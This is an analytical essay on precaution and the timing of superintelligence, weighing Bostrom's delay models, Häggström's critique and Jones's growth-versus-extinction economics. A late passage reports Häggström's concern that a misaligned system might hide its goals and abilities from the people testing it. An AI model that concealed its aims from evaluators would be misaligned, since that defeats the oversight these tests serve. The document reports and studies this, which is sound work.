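The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more ambitious objection in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that societies become safe by taking risks. An article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky for Econlib contrasts two strategies. *Anticipation* means preventing a harm before it happens. To do this well, people must know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to stop it without making things worse, and they seldom know all of that. *Resilience* means learning from harms and recovering from them. It requires general resources such as wealth,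 knowledge and good organisation, which help even against dangers that nobody predicted. Trial and error produces those resources, so a society that forbids risky trials may be less able to cope with the next disaster.

Wildavsky's evidence is that rich societies are safer than poor ones. In *Richer is Safer* (1980), he observed that Americans became safer from accidents and disease as their country industrialised from 1870 to 1970. According to Econlib, infant mortality fell from 140 deaths per thousand births in 1900 to about seven in 2000. Econlib also cites Peter Huber's estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

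This is good evidence that stopping economic growth would be dangerous, but it doesn't show that anticipation fails. Many of those children survived because clean water and vaccines prevented disease, and growth helped pay for that prevention. Wildavsky also acknowledged that the link between wealth and safety might not hold at the highest levels of wealth, and the countries now arguing about frontier AI are at those levels.

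The bioethicists Søren Holm and John Harris attacked the precautionary principle in a letter to *Nature* in 1999. spiked's *Taking the debate to Europe* (2004) reproduces part of the version they criticised, which required measures to "prevent the possibility of harm." They argued that uncertainty about a technology is greatest before anyone has made it, so a rule that stops work because of uncertainty would prevent the experiments that could reduce it. For example, they said, nobody could have tested genetically modified plants without first creating them.

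That is a strong argument against banning research, but a regulator can allow contained experiments and still forbid general sale. The distinction is harder to draw with AI, because a company has to train a powerful model before testing it, and some of the feared accidents could happen inside the company.

Harris and Holm later added that giving extra weight to evidence of harm would distort people's beliefs. But a regulator can act cautiously without believing that a substance is dangerous. Toxicologists, for example, usually set a limit for humans by taking a dose that seems acceptable in animals and dividing it by 100. They leave this margin for what they don't know, without claiming that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats, and can change it when they learn more.

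### Permission by default

Some critics have proposed rules of their own. In 2004, Max More, a philosopher and leading advocate of using technology to enhance human beings, published the *proactionary principle*, which places a high value on the freedom to innovate. It holds that before restricting a technology, people should judge its risks by the available science, not by popular fears, and count the benefits they would lose. Any restriction should be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm.

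More's proactionary principle is closer to the Rio version of the precautionary principle than its name suggests. More would allow a restriction whose benefits justified its costs, and the Rio version calls only for cost-effective measures. The main difference is that More explicitly tells regulators to count the opportunity cost of delay.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, defended *permissionless innovation* in a 2014 book of that name. He argued that people should be free to try new technologies and business models by default, and that society can usually deal with problems as they appear. In his view, anyone who wants a restriction must first make a compelling case that the technology will do serious harm. He accepts that some precaution may be necessary when the threatened harm is immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

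Thierer's rule is nearly the reverse of the Wingspread version. Under both, evidence can change the verdict, but they differ on what should happen while the evidence is inconclusive. Thierer's default works well for something like a new photo-sharing app, where the likely harms are modest and the company can change the product within days. It is much harder to defend if the necessary evidence would appear only after the damage.

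### When the worst case should decide

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024) quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. With option A, you receive either $100 or a gunshot wound. With option B, you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. You don't know the odds. Maximin recommends B, as would most people. The rule also avoids Sunstein's original objection, because it compares the options rather than rejecting each one for being risky.

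As a general rule, though, maximin is terrible. Clarke repeats an example from the economist John Harsanyi, in which someone can have a tedious, badly paid job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash, so maximin recommends the tedious job. Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions, the first three of which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls:

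1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have outcomes that they can hardly accept.
4. The threat is realistic.

The second condition is the hardest to meet when applying Gardiner's principle to AI. Sunstein objects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer cares a great deal about those gains, so the principle doesn't apply and neither supports nor opposes caution.

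Gardiner suggested that the condition could still hold for modified crops if people could end hunger without them. Clarke finds this implausible, because opponents of the crops obviously do care about hunger. But Gardiner's condition concerns only the extra gain from taking the risk. People can care a great deal about a goal and still give up little by choosing a safer way to reach it. If Pierson is right that researchers have not yet made full use of tools such as AlphaFold, then some of the medical benefit of frontier AI may be available without its risks. How much is available is an empirical question, and if forgoing frontier AI would mean losing a large share of the benefit, that would be a good reason not to use maximin.

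The first condition may also be too strict. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than aversion to unknown odds. People often give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. Sunstein himself notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a one per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. Giving bad outcomes extra weight could justify sacrificing somewhat more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe, but not an unlimited amount.

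The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to make the principle more precise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts with the demand that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat. People must then specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence they need and what precaution they will take. The completed rule must meet a test of *consistency*, which means it must not also recommend against its own precaution. *Efficiency* then requires people to choose the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

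Steel's method deals with Sunstein's paradox. The rule "ban anything that might kill somebody" is inconsistent because the ban might kill somebody too, but "require a safety test for anything that could credibly kill a billion people" is consistent unless the test itself could credibly kill that many. A critic who says the second rule forbids itself would have to show how a delay for testing could do that much damage. But Steel's method doesn't determine where to set the threshold, and people who disagree about AI will probably disagree about that too.

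### Too early to know, too late to change

Trial and error works only if people can change a technology after they discover what is wrong with it. David Collingridge described why this is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

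Both sides can use the *Collingridge dilemma*. Supporters of caution can say that society should restrict AI before businesses and governments depend on it. Opponents can reply that rules written too early will address problems that turn out to be minor. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open *option value*. For AI, this advice favours releasing a model in stages over publishing all its workings at once, which a company can't undo. It also favours a pause with a clear end date over a ban that might be politically difficult to repeal.

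### One technology under every rule

Suppose experts expect a new technology to save 200,000 lives a year for fifty years, or ten million in all. It also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, an average loss of eight million lives. A two-year test would have a 50 per cent chance of revealing the danger if it exists. Delaying the benefits for two years would lead to 400,000 deaths, but testing would save four million lives on average.

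Releasing the technology at once saves two million lives on average. Testing it first, and releasing it if the test finds nothing, saves about 5.6 million, while a ban saves none. This calculation leaves out future generations. On the impersonal view, their loss could make a ban the best option.

| Rule | Recommendation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Test | The danger is unproved, but the test is worth its cost |
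| Wingspread Statement | Test or ban | It depends on how much proof the maker must provide |
| Strong version, as Sunstein defines it | None | Every option might cause deaths |
| Maximin without conditions | Ban | The test could miss the danger, and then everyone might die |
| Gardiner's restricted maximin | None | The odds are known and the gains are large |
| Steel's principle | Test, or something stricter | It depends on whether the remaining risk, one in 2,000, meets the safety target |
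| Wildavsky's resilience | Small trials, if people could survive a failure | Otherwise nobody could learn from it |
| More's proactionary principle | Test | The expected benefit justifies the delay |
| Thierer's permissionless innovation | Release, unless critics make a compelling case | It depends on whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough |

The rules lead to much more similar decisions when people can recover from the harm. Suppose the worst case is instead that the technology kills 10,000 people before engineers fix it. At one chance in a thousand, the average loss is ten lives, and a two-year test would be absurd because 400,000 people would die from the delay. The Rio version would allow immediate release, as would More and Thierer. Even maximin would, because the worst case under a ban is worse than the worst case under release. Only a version that required proof of complete safety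 would still prohibit it.

Nobody has a figure for AI as reliable as one in a thousand. If the maker and its critics both have weak evidence, the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle favours the critics and Thierer's rule favours the maker. Much of the dispute about precaution is over which side to favour in that case, although each side often talks as if the other didn't care whether people died.

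The possibility of extinction is a special problem for trial and error. Suppose each trial of a technology has one chance in a thousand of killing everyone. People would learn very little from a hundred safe trials, because they would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving that many anyway. They would need about 3,000 safe trials to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below one in a thousand. But if the risk was one in a thousand, that many trials would have a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone.

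Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance, so this case doesn't refute him. He could also reply that big disasters often follow smaller ones that engineers can learn from. Smaller failures may well come first with AI too, but they would help only if they resembled the fatal one closely enough for people to recognise the danger and left them time to stop.

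## Bostrom's calculations of the cost of delay

Nick Bostrom has calculated the cost of delay twice and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he concluded that people should care much more about avoiding existential risk than about getting new technology early. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he found that launching superintelligence could be worthwhile even if it was quite likely to kill everyone. The main difference is that the 2003 calculation includes everyone who might ever live, while the 2026 one includes only people already alive.

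### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's 2003 argument starts from the energy of stars, which goes to waste when it could be sustaining human lives. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains roughly ten trillion stars, and he supposed that ten billion people could live around each one. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

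Bostrom concluded that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed, even though these losses look like an overwhelming case for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay loses only a small part of what the future could contain, while extinction loses all of it. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose one per cent of that time, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose the same amount on average. He therefore estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

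Counting future people enormously increases both *B*, the yearly benefit in the earlier formula, and *H*, the number of people a disaster would kill or prevent from living. But *H* becomes about a billion times as large as *B*, because each year of delay loses only one year of the future rather than all of it.

The result depends on two assumptions that are easy to miss. One is that a good life matters as much in a million years as it does now. Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold even with some discounting of the future. But at 3 per cent a year, a rate he uses in parts of the 2026 paper, the ten million years would shrink to about four months. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting, since it makes suffering less important merely because it happens later.

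The other assumption is that nothing else threatens humanity during the delay. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence could remove them, a ten-year delay would cancel the one-percentage-point reduction in risk that caution had achieved. So the 2003 argument supports a long delay that makes superintelligence safer, but it gives little reason to keep waiting once safety work has stopped making progress.

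Bostrom was already thinking about superintelligence at the time. His 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* discussed whether to speed up or slow down its development, and argued that its designers must give it human-friendly motivations because it might become unstoppably powerful.

"Astronomical Waste" also briefly considers people who take a person-affecting view. They have more reason to want fast progress, because people alive today can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die. They would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom didn't calculate that balance in 2003, and the 2026 paper is largely an attempt to do so.

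### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Some writers compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is a bad comparison because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The patient may die during the operation. Without it, the chance of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up, and the patient probably has only months to live.

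For humanity, the disease is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. If it works, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such people have about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, and anyone who kept that chance forever would live for another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the probability of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

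(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

Most of that 97 per cent comes from the assumption that superintelligence would stop ageing. If it only gave people 20 extra years, so that they had 60 left on average, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. People who expect AI to cure cancer but not old age should therefore accept much less risk than Bostrom's 97 per cent, even if they care only about people alive today.

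The calculation also leaves out launching later, the option that most supporters of caution want. At a 50 per cent risk, launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years, far better than the 40 expected if AI is never launched. But if safety research could cut the risk to 19 per cent in a little over nine years, waiting would raise life expectancy to about 910 years, even after allowing for the people who died in the meantime.

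### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model calculates how long the wait should be. In a simplified version, a fraction *m* of people die each year, and safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe, *p*, by a fraction *g* each year. This version leaves out the value of the years people live before the launch, since they are few compared with 1,400.

Waiting another year has a cost, because a fraction *m* of people die who would otherwise have had a 1 − *p* chance of a very long life. That loss is *m* × (1 − *p*). The benefit is that the risk falls by *g* × *p* for everyone else. Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal, which happens when

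*p* = *m* / (*m* + *g*).

If *m* is 2.5 per cent and *g* is 10 per cent, people should launch once the risk falls to 20 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, that takes about nine years.

Bostrom's fuller model gives 9.4 years for the same case. The table below shows some of his other results, with a column for each initial level of risk. Each entry is the delay that gives existing people the longest life expectancy.

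| Yearly fall in risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

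The longest delays come when the starting risk is high and safety research makes fairly slow progress. If research is very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little, so they might as well launch while more of them are alive.

If researchers make no progress, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, even at a 95 per cent risk of killing everyone, because waiting wouldn't help and everyone would eventually die anyway. Bad news about safety research can therefore be a reason to hurry. Most people would probably take the same news as a reason not to launch at all, which suggests that they care about something besides their own life expectancy.

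### 170,000 deaths a day, or 560,000

The number of deaths that Bostrom cites does not match the death rate in his model. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, he assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, whatever their age. With 8.2 billion people, that would be about 205 million deaths a year, or 560,000 a day. The real figure is 170,000 a day, or about 0.76 per cent of the population a year.

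Both numbers can be right about the average time people have left, because real deaths are concentrated among the old. Most people alive now are young enough that they have little risk of dying in the next decade or two. Bostrom's model gives everyone the same death rate, so it exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay.

With a death rate of 0.76 per cent in the simplified rule, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 7 per cent rather than 20 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, reaching that level takes about 20 years instead of nine. This is probably too long, since today's population would age in the meantime, raising its death rate. The best delay should be between nine and 20 years.

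Bostrom's general conclusion that the best delays are much shorter than a lifetime still holds after a change from nine years to about fifteen. But the change matters a good deal to a debate about how long a pause should last, and it roughly halves the chance of disaster that is acceptable under the model.

### What another thousand years is worth

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as one lived now. People who care less about distant years have less to gain from launching and about as much to lose. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years at today's value, while 40 years are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk under the simple test would then fall from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

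Discounting can also change the timing a great deal. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by only 1 per cent a year, it raises Bostrom's best delay from zero to 29 years. With an 80 per cent risk, the best delay rises from 14 years to 76. Where safety research is fast, discounting makes hardly any difference because the delays are short anyway.

If life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, people have more reason to hurry. In the case with a 50 per cent risk falling by 1 per cent a year, the best choice is again to launch immediately. Beyond a certain point, however, further improvements in that future life give people no more reason to hurry. If it is good enough, almost all that matters is whether they live to reach it, and both launching too early and dying of old age can prevent that.

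People may also value their thousandth year of life less than their fiftieth. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this with a standard formula from economics, and he bases the size of the adjustment on health research. If the risk of killing everyone starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the discount rate is 3 per cent, and life is twice as good after the launch, the adjustment lengthens the best delay from 6.7 years to 8.4. The risk at launch would then be 21 per cent.

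The risk aversion in this calculation is fairly mild. Leaving discounting aside, someone with this level of risk aversion and 40 years left would accept a coin toss between immediate death and about 102 years of life. Many people would refuse, and the model's optimal delay would be longer for them. The economist Charles Jones's models of growth and extinction are also very sensitive to how quickly extra benefits lose their value.

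Bostrom considers a stronger version of this idea, the "full cup" view that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond it is not much better. He agrees that the best delay would be significantly longer if this were true. He rejects the view because old age is unpleasant today for reasons that superintelligence might remove, such as pain and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would want to live another thousand years.

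The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the simplified example, a group with an average of ten years left to live should launch at once at a 50 per cent risk, while a group with 60 years left should wait about 12 years, until the risk is 14 per cent. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable generally have reason to want an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many moral views do, shortens the best delay further.

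This may be the most persuasive part of his argument, because it explains why a dying patient could reasonably disagree with Emma Pierson about waiting. Some dying patients, though, have children or grandchildren and would rather protect them. Bostrom recognises this, but thinks such feelings roughly cancel out across the population, because young people also care about their parents.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

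In the models so far, superintelligence is ready to launch and safety research improves it at a steady rate. But Bostrom expects safety research to progress quickly when the system is first built and soon slow down. Before the system exists, researchers can only study its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can experiment on it directly and perhaps use its abilities to help them.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. If the risk is 50 per cent today, it will be about 39 per cent when the system is ready. It then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 3.6 months, 25 per cent for the next year and 5 per cent for the five years after that. The optimal length for a pause in his model is 1.3 years, which brings the risk down to about 20 per cent.

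If people could also bring the system's arrival forward, doing so would often be the best choice under the model. Suppose the system would normally arrive in ten years, with the same 50 per cent risk at the start and the same rates of progress. The best plan is then to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom's slogan for this approach is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and the reasoning is that hurrying gets researchers sooner to the period when their work is most productive.

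Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in Bostrom's results because the two fastest periods of research end at exactly those times. The model therefore shows that people should stop waiting after a little over a year if most of the useful work can be done by then, which isn't independent evidence that a pause should be short. Someone who expects safety research on a finished system to take a decade could put that into the same model and get a much longer pause.

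There is also reason to doubt the burst, because the finished system might deceive the people testing it. Criticizing a remark by Dario Amodei, Häggström argues that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one with goals its makers didn't intend, might hide both its goals and its abilities. He says there is growing evidence that existing AI models are beginning to understand their own situation well enough for this to be a concern. If the finished system can do this, having it in the laboratory might help testers less than Bostrom expects, and the danger could begin before anyone decides to launch it.

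One version of Bostrom's calculations includes imperfect tests. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster fails a test 20 per cent of the time, so it usually passes. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Even so, they help. In the scenario where the system is five years away and decision-makers are unsure how dangerous it is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk from 20 per cent to 17. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years but slightly increases the risk.

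The best plan in this version is a rule for responding to evidence, with no launch date fixed in advance. That seems right, and more useful than any particular number of months. It also fits poorly with the argument for launching as soon as possible, because the evidence will sometimes favor waiting longer. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails.

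Other ways to save lives would reduce the risk of dying while waiting for superintelligence. Suppose people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence. A 50-year delay would then involve less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now, and Bostrom says it might be worth accepting. He never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap because that likelihood affects how long people should wait. He discusses safety research in detail but does not do the same for medical research.

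### Killing 97 per cent to save the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also mean the fraction of people expected to die. On that reading, a treatment could kill 97 per cent of humanity today, give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each, and still pass the simple test. It would give an average of 42 years per person, which is more than 40, but nearly everyone would regard it as monstrous.

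Bostrom has replied that the test was meant only to show when a launch would raise life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. His later models account for some of what the test ignores. He also argues that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technological progress continue. Even if everyone has the same chance, the lottery leaves a few people with enormously long lives and the rest with nothing.

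The first reply is fair, so nobody should quote the 97 per cent figure as a risk worth taking. The others are weaker. A company that launches a system with a high chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting progress continue. Bostrom's gamble avoids unequal outcomes partly because everybody dies if it fails. Anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival has a reason to think extinction worse than the result of the lottery, which would leave about 250 million people to carry on.

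The comparison also applies to the later models. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best policy in the timing model is to wait almost nine years and then launch at a 32 per cent risk. In terms of expected life-years, launching at that risk is equivalent to a treatment that kills about a third of humanity.

The calculations also make failure look milder than it might be, because the worst outcome they allow is death. A badly designed superintelligence, or a tyrant with a well-designed one, could inflict something worse. The calculations also assume that everybody gets the long life if the launch succeeds. Bostrom's figures are conservative in assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, since it might not. But survivors under its control, or under a tyrant's, may not get 1,400 good years.

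### People who don't exist yet

All these calculations leave out future generations. At the top of the web version, Bostrom warns that they don't cover everything that matters to the choice of date. He had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but set it aside to keep the paper from getting longer, and he says it might never get done.

Bostrom defends the narrower question as worth studying. He doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole of morality, but he thinks a sensible mixture of moral views might give it some weight. He has pointed out that governments already spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in thousands of years. But people can care less about future generations and still care whether they exist. Many people alive today want their grandchildren to have grandchildren, and a calculation that counts only their own years of life leaves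 out that wish.

Even modest concern for the future makes a big difference to the timing. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, existing people do best by waiting 9.4 years and launching at a risk of about 19 per cent. If they gave up a tenth of the life expectancy this offers, they could wait nearly 20 years and launch at about 6 per cent. They would still expect to live for more than 800 years on average. Even a fairly selfish person could think that sacrifice worthwhile to make the species more likely to survive.

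On a fully impersonal view, the deaths of existing people during the wait hardly affect the total, and the main drawback of delay is that something else might destroy humanity first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by D. Binder that weighs this danger against the risk from superintelligence. The simplified rule can do the same if *m* stands for the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If *m* is 0.1 per cent, and the risk from superintelligence starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under the rule is when that risk reaches about 1 per cent, which would take about 37 years.

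Either view can justify waiting and eventually launching, but the impersonal view requires a far safer system before launch. Anyone who supports the 37-year delay it implies should be willing to acknowledge that more than two billion people would die in that time at the current rate.

### Nobody asked the patient

Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, an omission he thinks shows "a shockingly elitist mindset." A surgeon normally needs a patient's permission, and launching superintelligence would be like operating on eight billion patients at once, including those who had refused. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

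Supporters of speed can answer that nobody consented to waiting either. A pause harms dying patients who might have voted for a launch but could be outvoted by a healthy majority. But people who vote to wait can vote again next year, which they couldn't do after a disastrous launch. Requiring consent also wouldn't necessarily favour delay, since a majority might well agree to a launch once the risk was low enough.

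Häggström also doubts that Bostrom is measuring what people want. He thinks that if you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI disaster they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would reject 95 per cent, 20 per cent and probably even 1 per cent. Bostrom could reply that they haven't thought it through, which Häggström calls paternalism. He doesn't object to all paternalism, but he objects to exposing people to a 95 per cent risk of death for the chance of a very long life.

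He is guessing about the answers, and people's first reaction to a strange question isn't always their considered opinion. Many people also accept small risks for much smaller benefits whenever they drive. Still, if people would refuse a 1 per cent risk after careful thought, a social planner who took it on their behalf would be ignoring the patients whose lives are supposed to justify the operation.

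Häggström's harshest accusation is that Bostrom has set himself up for a *motte-and-bailey* tactic, in which he could promote the bold claim that humanity should hurry towards superintelligence and, when attacked, retreat to the modest claim that hurrying would follow if only existing people's well-being mattered. Häggström imagines Bostrom disowning the policy by saying he was just following a calculation. Häggström thinks scholars are responsible for which calculations they publish first, especially if superintelligence might arrive before they publish the others.

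The charge is partly fair. Bostrom doesn't hide the restriction to existing people, which is in the paper's subtitle and which he states several times. But he also writes, without that condition, that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and readers are more likely to repeat a slogan about harbours than a footnote about population ethics. In the PDF, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while in the web version this "becomes plausible." The weaker wording is more accurate, because the claim depends on how good the technology turns out to be.

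None of this shows that Bostrom's mathematics is wrong, and Häggström doesn't say it is. Bostrom's interest in existing people isn't entirely new either, since in 2003 he had already reached a similar view of what they should want. He has changed which of the two calculations he develops at length.

### A dial that nobody controls

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. The models assume that somebody can choose the launch date, but nobody fully controls it. He also lists many ways a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

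Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading company uses some of its lead for extra safety work. This needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might push development into the military or go on too long. A worldwide prohibition would leave nowhere for the work to continue, so he thinks it is the most likely to become permanent. He sees more promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that they have done so.

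A developer's lead may be too short for the pause Bostrom prefers. He thinks any lead a developer has is a matter of months. That could be enough for the 3.6-month pause in his models but not for the 1.3-year one. "Swift to harbor" would also encourage everyone to race, and companies that arrive at nearly the same time would find it hard to be "slow to berth". His advice therefore works much better if an agreement is in place before the system is ready.

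Others have used the same argument against any pause now. In the LessWrong forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy writes that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. According to the post, AI has advanced quickly because investors keep putting more money into it, and if a pause broke that momentum, it would be hard to restart. Progress would then depend on gradual improvements in computer chips.

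Investors may well lose interest during a pause, so one meant to last six months could delay progress for longer. But comparing this with never building superintelligence exaggerates the loss, because chips would still improve slowly and the result would be a long delay. Under some of Bostrom's own assumptions, a long delay is best even for people alive today. With a 3 per cent discount rate and a 50 per cent risk that safety research cuts by 1 per cent a year, he calculates that the best delay for them is 29 years.

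## Economic models of growth, risk and irreversible harm

Bostrom's models measure outcomes in years of life. Economists who study the same choice also count income, so they can ask how much danger a society should accept to get richer, and whether it should wait when a mistake would be irreversible. In some of their calculations, a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth accepting, while in others a one-in-fifty chance is too high. A few assumptions explain most of that difference.

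### Fifty-five times richer

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who wants to maximise total wellbeing and must decide how long to run a powerful AI. The AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, compared with the 2 per cent typical of the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, a figure Jones says he made up.

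The planner should continue while the extra growth is worth more than the lives at risk. Estimates of what Americans will pay for safety imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. A 1 per cent annual risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, and the AI adds 10 per cent, so the planner continues. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and the planner stops when it is worth ten times annual consumption. If the annual risk were 2 per cent, the equivalent loss would be 12 per cent from the start, and the planner would never turn the AI on.

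The stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *relative risk aversion*. When this number is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 33 per cent. When relative risk aversion is 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before. The planner then stops after four and a half years, with people 57 per cent richer and a total risk of 4 per cent.

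A simple example, which uses Jones's figures but is not in his paper, shows why the gap is so wide. Suppose an AI either multiplies everyone's consumption by 55 at once or kills everyone. Count death as 0 and a year of life today as 6. With logarithmic utility, the extra consumption raises the value of a year from 6 to 10, so the gamble is worth taking if the risk is below 1 − 6/10, or 40 per cent. With a risk aversion of 2, the same increase in consumption raises the value of a year only to 6.98, so the highest acceptable risk is about 14 per cent. Even infinite wealth would barely raise that limit, because the value of a year can never exceed 7.

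Jones's own cutoffs for a single gamble are mostly lower, because people who refuse the AI still get 2 per cent richer every year. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner should accept. "Longer lives" means AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite income | Infinite income and longer lives |
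|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite income. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility for gambles this large. It doesn't show that 2 is the right coefficient of relative risk aversion, but with a coefficient of either 2 or 3, the planner would accept only a low risk of extinction when AI only makes people richer.

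Poorer people have more to gain from growth. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 13 times a year's consumption to someone who consumes twice the American average, but only two and a half times to someone who consumes half of it. By Jones's rule, the first person should want to stop the AI immediately and the second should want to keep it running. A pause could therefore seem a small sacrifice to rich countries but a large one to poor countries, provided that poor countries would share in the growth.

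### Why longer lives matter more than money

At a risk aversion of 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable extinction risk from 4.9 per cent to 29 per cent. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as that risk. A rich person gets little from another million dollars, but a second century of life can be as good as the first. At Jones's discount rate, the extra years make a lifetime worth a third more, which would justify a 25 per cent risk even if nobody became richer.

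So the delay argument is much stronger when it is about cures than when it is about economic growth. But Jones, like Bostrom in his simplest test, leaves out the option of using AI later. With Jones's death rates, waiting a year would mean that an additional 0.5 per cent of the population died. If each death counts equally and income is ignored, the wait is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. This condition is far easier to meet than a requirement to get the risk below 29 per cent before anyone may proceed, but far stricter than the assumption that any gain in safety justifies a delay.

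Jones notes that waiting may be best while people can still lower the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online extension of his model, adds the option of pausing. Its author corrected a coding error in August 2025, and the update reports that, with the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

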